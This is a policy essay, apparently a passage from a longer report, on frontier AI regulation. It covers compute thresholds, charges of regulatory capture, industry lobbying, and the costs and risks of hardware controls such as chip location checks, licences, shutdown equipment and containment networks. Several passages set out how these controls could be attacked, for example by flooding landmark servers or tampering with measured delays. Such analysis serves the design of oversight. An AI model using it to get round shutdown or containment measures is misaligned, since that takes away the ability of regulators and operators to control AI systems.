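David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, says frontier AI rules could hurt small developers. In October 2026 he attacked a draft safety bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, and he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he repeated the criticism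 on 30 November. It also reports that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, 100 times the threshold.

A rough calculation supports Sacks on the threshold. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion. Sacks is an investor with an interest in light rules for start-ups, but that does not affect the calculation.

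The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a broader accusation about the September essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. It argues that regulation would crush new competitors, while slower progress would let unprofitable companies cut their spending without losing their lead. It compares Amodei to the bootleggers in an old story, who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they sold alcohol illegally, while Baptists supported the bans on principle. An alliance of this kind campaigned for the 1977 scrubber law.

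Its strongest evidence is Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies can discuss safety. Firms allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could also use those discussions to limit competition. The article also says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $500 million. A smaller company would presumably need less evaluation, but probably not proportionally less.

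The charge does not fit some of Amodei's proposals well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his November outline, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would slow the leading companies most and give their rivals time to catch up. Anthropic also says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These facts do not prove that Amodei's motives are pure, but a rule that benefits its sponsor can still be worthwhile.

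### Thresholds that spare small firms

Lawmakers have responded to the charge that these rules favor incumbents by exempting smaller developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only above $100 million in training costs and $500 million in revenue. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. A fixed cost of $20 million a year is at most 4% of revenue for a company that meets a $500 million threshold. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a rule whose only threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

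The same thresholds can exempt dangerous systems. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can reproduce much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. A start-up with no sales yet that spent $5 million distilling a model with strong hacking skills would fall below both of the kill switch bill's thresholds.

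The effect of a threshold also changes as chips improve. If the price of computing halves, smaller firms can afford to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold set at that level covers more of them. A threshold of $100 million would exempt more capable models, because the same money would buy twice as much computation. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

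The Center would prefer a definition based on what a model can do, which officials would update regularly. That would target the danger more directly, but a small developer would have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it. The government could pay for those tests and for any equipment a dangerous small model needed. This would cost taxpayers something, but it would protect competition without leaving the model uncontained.

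### Who lobbied for what

Chipmakers, companies that sell tracking technology, and AI developers have different interests in each kind of equipment:

| | Location checks on exports | Chips that limit workloads | Shutdown and containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chipmakers** | Pay for them and may lose foreign sales | Pay for the design and may lose sales | Pay little |
| **Tracking companies** | May gain customers | Gain little | Gain little |
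| **AI developers** | Pay little, and American ones gain if Chinese rivals get fewer chips | Pay through dearer or slower chips | Pay most of the cost |

Chipmakers have mostly lobbied against restrictions. Their trade association opposed the Chip Security Act, and *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his 2025 bill, the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese ones could. Nvidia has since become more accommodating, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it looked for Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive testified in December.

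Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in June to support the Chip Security Act. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* (2026), which relays an NBC News report, quotes their claim that better verification would bring chipmakers "increased sales" and "faster export approvals". The six companies could be right, but they would also be well placed to sell the verification.

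Amodei has lobbied for export controls, which mainly burden chipmakers and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but he has also asked for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body closer to self-regulation, modelled on the brokers' regulator. Such a body could spread the cost of inspections across the industry, but its largest members would probably have the most say in how much safety equipment they had to buy.

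## Harm the equipment could itself cause

A safety device can add risks as well as remove them. Attackers may break into it, a fault may stop machines that should be running, officials may abuse it, and customers who distrust it may buy elsewhere. A full analysis subtracts the expected cost of all this:

Net benefit = harm prevented − cost of the device − (q × D) − profit on lost sales

Here q is the yearly chance that an attack, a fault or an abuse of the device does serious damage, and D is the size of that damage. In the running example, the device leaves society $40 million a year better off. If it could also cause $5 billion of damage, a 0.8% chance of that happening each year would cancel the gain. Losing about $53 million of chip sales a year would also cancel it, assuming that Nvidia's margin is about 75% and that no other customer buys the chips.

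### The Clipper Chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency had developed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves. The scheme was voluntary for both manufacturers and customers.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let a user keep the encryption while shutting the police out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, misleadingly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the government's back door. The flaw reduced the chip's value to the police more than it endangered honest users.

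Only one commercial phone ever contained the chip, and political support for it disappeared. It had too few users to show whether the government could keep millions of keys safe. Customers rejected the chip before any break-in occurred. A mandate could take that choice away from American buyers, but foreign buyers could still look for a supplier outside American control.

### The wiretap law of 1994

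The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to build their networks so that they could intercept a particular customer's calls when the police had a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995, and companies generally paid for newer equipment themselves. Regulators extended the requirement to broadband providers in 2005.

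In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A month later the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the intruders had copied some information covered by law-enforcement requests. Such information is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal whom the police are watching. China denied involvement.

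The break-in does not prove that the law was a mistake. The intruders also took ordinary call records, so the companies would have had a serious breach even without wiretap equipment. Police had also used the equipment for decades, and an analyst would have to count the crimes it helped them solve. But the longer such equipment stays in place, the more likely it is that someone will eventually break in. If the chance of a break-in is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45%.

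### Would a location check be a back door?

Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip in its case against built-in controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post it published in August 2025, calls a hardware kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its processors run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres, so a flaw in a switch built into all of them could cause harm well outside AI development.

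The post argues against the power to disable a chip but accepts optional software that the owner controls. Nvidia went further in November 2026, when it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its location software, which it called "a secure tool". Nvidia evidently believes that a compulsory location check can be safe, at least when it runs the check itself.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects to location checks. It was writing about the 2025 drafts, and the Senate's version required officials to study ways to modify chips that smugglers had acquired. The Center mainly fears that a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where allied governments and armed forces keep their chips, or disable them. It adds that older chips could keep the flaw long after the rules changed.

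R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) identifies two targets for attackers: the trusted execution environment, which is the sealed-off area of the chip that would sign its replies, and the network of 39 to 500 landmark servers that would send the pings. Attackers could flood those servers with traffic or tamper with the delays they measure.

Supporters reply that the security features already exist. The CAIS Action Fund points out that modern AI chips can prove their identity to a remote computer, and that Nvidia markets this feature to cloud customers. A location check would extend the feature through a software update, and the new software could not read or stop the chip's work. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, adds that interference can only make a chip look further away, which would draw attention to it.

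The supporters have the better argument about the danger of a shutdown, because if every landmark server failed, officials would lose track of the chips but the chips would keep working. The sealed-off area already produces proofs for outside computers, so R Street also goes too far when it says that a network path would defeat the area's whole purpose. But R Street is right that new code can contain mistakes, and this code would sit in one of the most sensitive parts of the chip. The Commerce Department could have outside experts attack the code before requiring it, and could accept audits from military sites that keep their chips offline.

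Supporters are less convincing about privacy. The CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of smuggling or tampering. But Huizenga's June 2026 text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip abroad. A ping locates a chip only to within about 50 miles, so a spy could learn much more by stealing that record than by intercepting pings.

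The CAIS Action Fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June text neither requires nor forbids them. Congress could satisfy both sides by writing a ban into the Act, and supporters would lose nothing if they want only location checks.

### The power to stop a chip

The danger from an attack or a fault depends mainly on what the equipment is able to do:

| | Worst result of a break-in | Likely result of a fault | Power it gives officials |
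|---|---|---|---|
| **Location checks** | Attackers learn where chips are and who uses them | False alarms | To find chips |
| **Licences that chips must renew** | Attackers stop chips belonging to many owners | Working chips stop | To stop any owner's chips |
| **Shutdown equipment** | Attackers stop one operator's service | An outage at that operator | To order a stop, which the operator carries out |
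| **Containment networks** | Attackers reopen a blocked connection | Slower research | Very little |

Nvidia's objection is strongest against licences, which Representative Foster wants to require in a separate bill next year. Suppose a million chips need a new licence every 90 days and their owners always renew on the last day. About 11,000 licences would expire each day, so a one-day failure of the licensing office's computers would stop about 11,000 chips. Letting owners renew 30 days early would prevent nearly all of these stoppages, but a smuggled chip could then run for up to 30 days longer.

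A faulty update to the rules could do more damage, because it might reach every chip at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. An update that stopped 50 one-gigawatt data centres for a day would waste about $1.2 billion (about $23 million each), not counting customers' losses. A regulator could limit this risk by sending each update to a small share of chips first.

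Shutdown equipment in a data centre carries a smaller risk, because an attacker who reached one company's power switches could not stop another company's chips. A break-in could still be serious if hospitals or banks depended on that company's model and had no backup. Containment equipment mostly removes connections, so it should give attackers fewer ways in.

Combining two devices can create a risk that neither has alone. If a chip had to pass a location check to renew its licence, an attack on the landmark servers could eventually shut down chips worldwide.

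### Misuse by governments

A government can misuse such equipment without breaking into anything. Officials who controlled licences could refuse to renew them for a company that had criticised the president, or threaten another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Even a list of chips and their users could help officials choose a company to pressure.

Sharma (2026), an Indian economic analyst, takes the foreign buyer's view in *'Kill switch'*. He imagines a country's defence system failing because the United States has ordered a chipmaker to switch off its processors. He acknowledges that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to disabling customers' chips over an export violation.

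The fear is still reasonable. The Commerce Department needed no special hardware to restrict access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, because Anthropic controlled the service. A foreign company that runs its own model on its own chips is much less exposed to such an order, but licensed chips would remove that protection.

The flexHEG design would reduce the danger because several governments would have to approve each new rule, but they might take too long to agree in an emergency. Under an American licensing scheme, an American agency or company would probably hold the keys, which would do little to reassure foreign buyers. To limit abuse by the US government at home, Congress could require officials to get a judge's approval before refusing to renew a licence, and to keep a public record of every refusal.

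### China's reaction and the risk of lost sales

China objected before any tracking requirement existed. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published its denial in English and Chinese.

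A year later, Beijing condemned the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's foreign ministry also accused the United States of "economic coercion" in November 2026, but it was attacking a new licensing rule, not tracking (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

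CSIS expects Beijing to use even limited tracking as an argument for buying Chinese chips. It also warns that customers elsewhere could turn to suppliers they consider more neutral, and suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit. It draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. But rising costs also influenced them, and a device that only reports a location gives Washington much less control than the jet's software.

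Customers would also need another supplier before they could stop buying American chips. In 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was still far behind American chipmakers in quality and scale. That makes a sudden loss of customers unlikely, but the risk will grow if Chinese chips improve.

There is little evidence of sales lost to fear of tracking, and CSIS gives no figure. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Suspicion of the chip may have contributed, but China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia has stopped selling the more advanced H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. American restrictions, rather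 than fear of tracking, could explain much of this.

The Chip Security Act would matter more in countries that can still buy advanced chips, such as Malaysia. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose more about which companies buy its chips, to help prevent illegal re-exports. This is some evidence against the fear that buyers' governments will reject checks, although a minister may support disclosure and still object to an American licence.

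The profit lost from even a small drop in sales could exceed the direct cost of location checks. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $37,500 a chip and a 75% margin, Nvidia would lose $12.5 million in annual profit if foreign customers bought about 440 fewer chips a year.

### Could verified chips reach more countries?

Supporters expect the hardware to increase chip sales. The May 2025 bill stated that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. The CAIS Action Fund argues that officials who cannot tell where chips go must either restrict exports to whole regions or tolerate smuggling.

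Events in November 2026 support part of this argument. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of illegal re-export. According to Lowyat.NET, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Asian countries. If location checks persuaded Commerce to approve those sales, chipmakers could gain more business than they lost to distrust.

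But Commerce has not promised that. The June text requires the department to report any recommendations for looser rules on chips with security mechanisms, but it could recommend none. It might also keep its restrictions to prevent remote rental, which a location check would not detect.

Congress could give customers something in return for accepting the checks by exempting verified chips from some licence requirements in named countries, provided that the chips' owners also checked who was renting them. Sales in those countries would show whether customers thought the exemption was enough. CNAS proposed a similar incentive in 2024.
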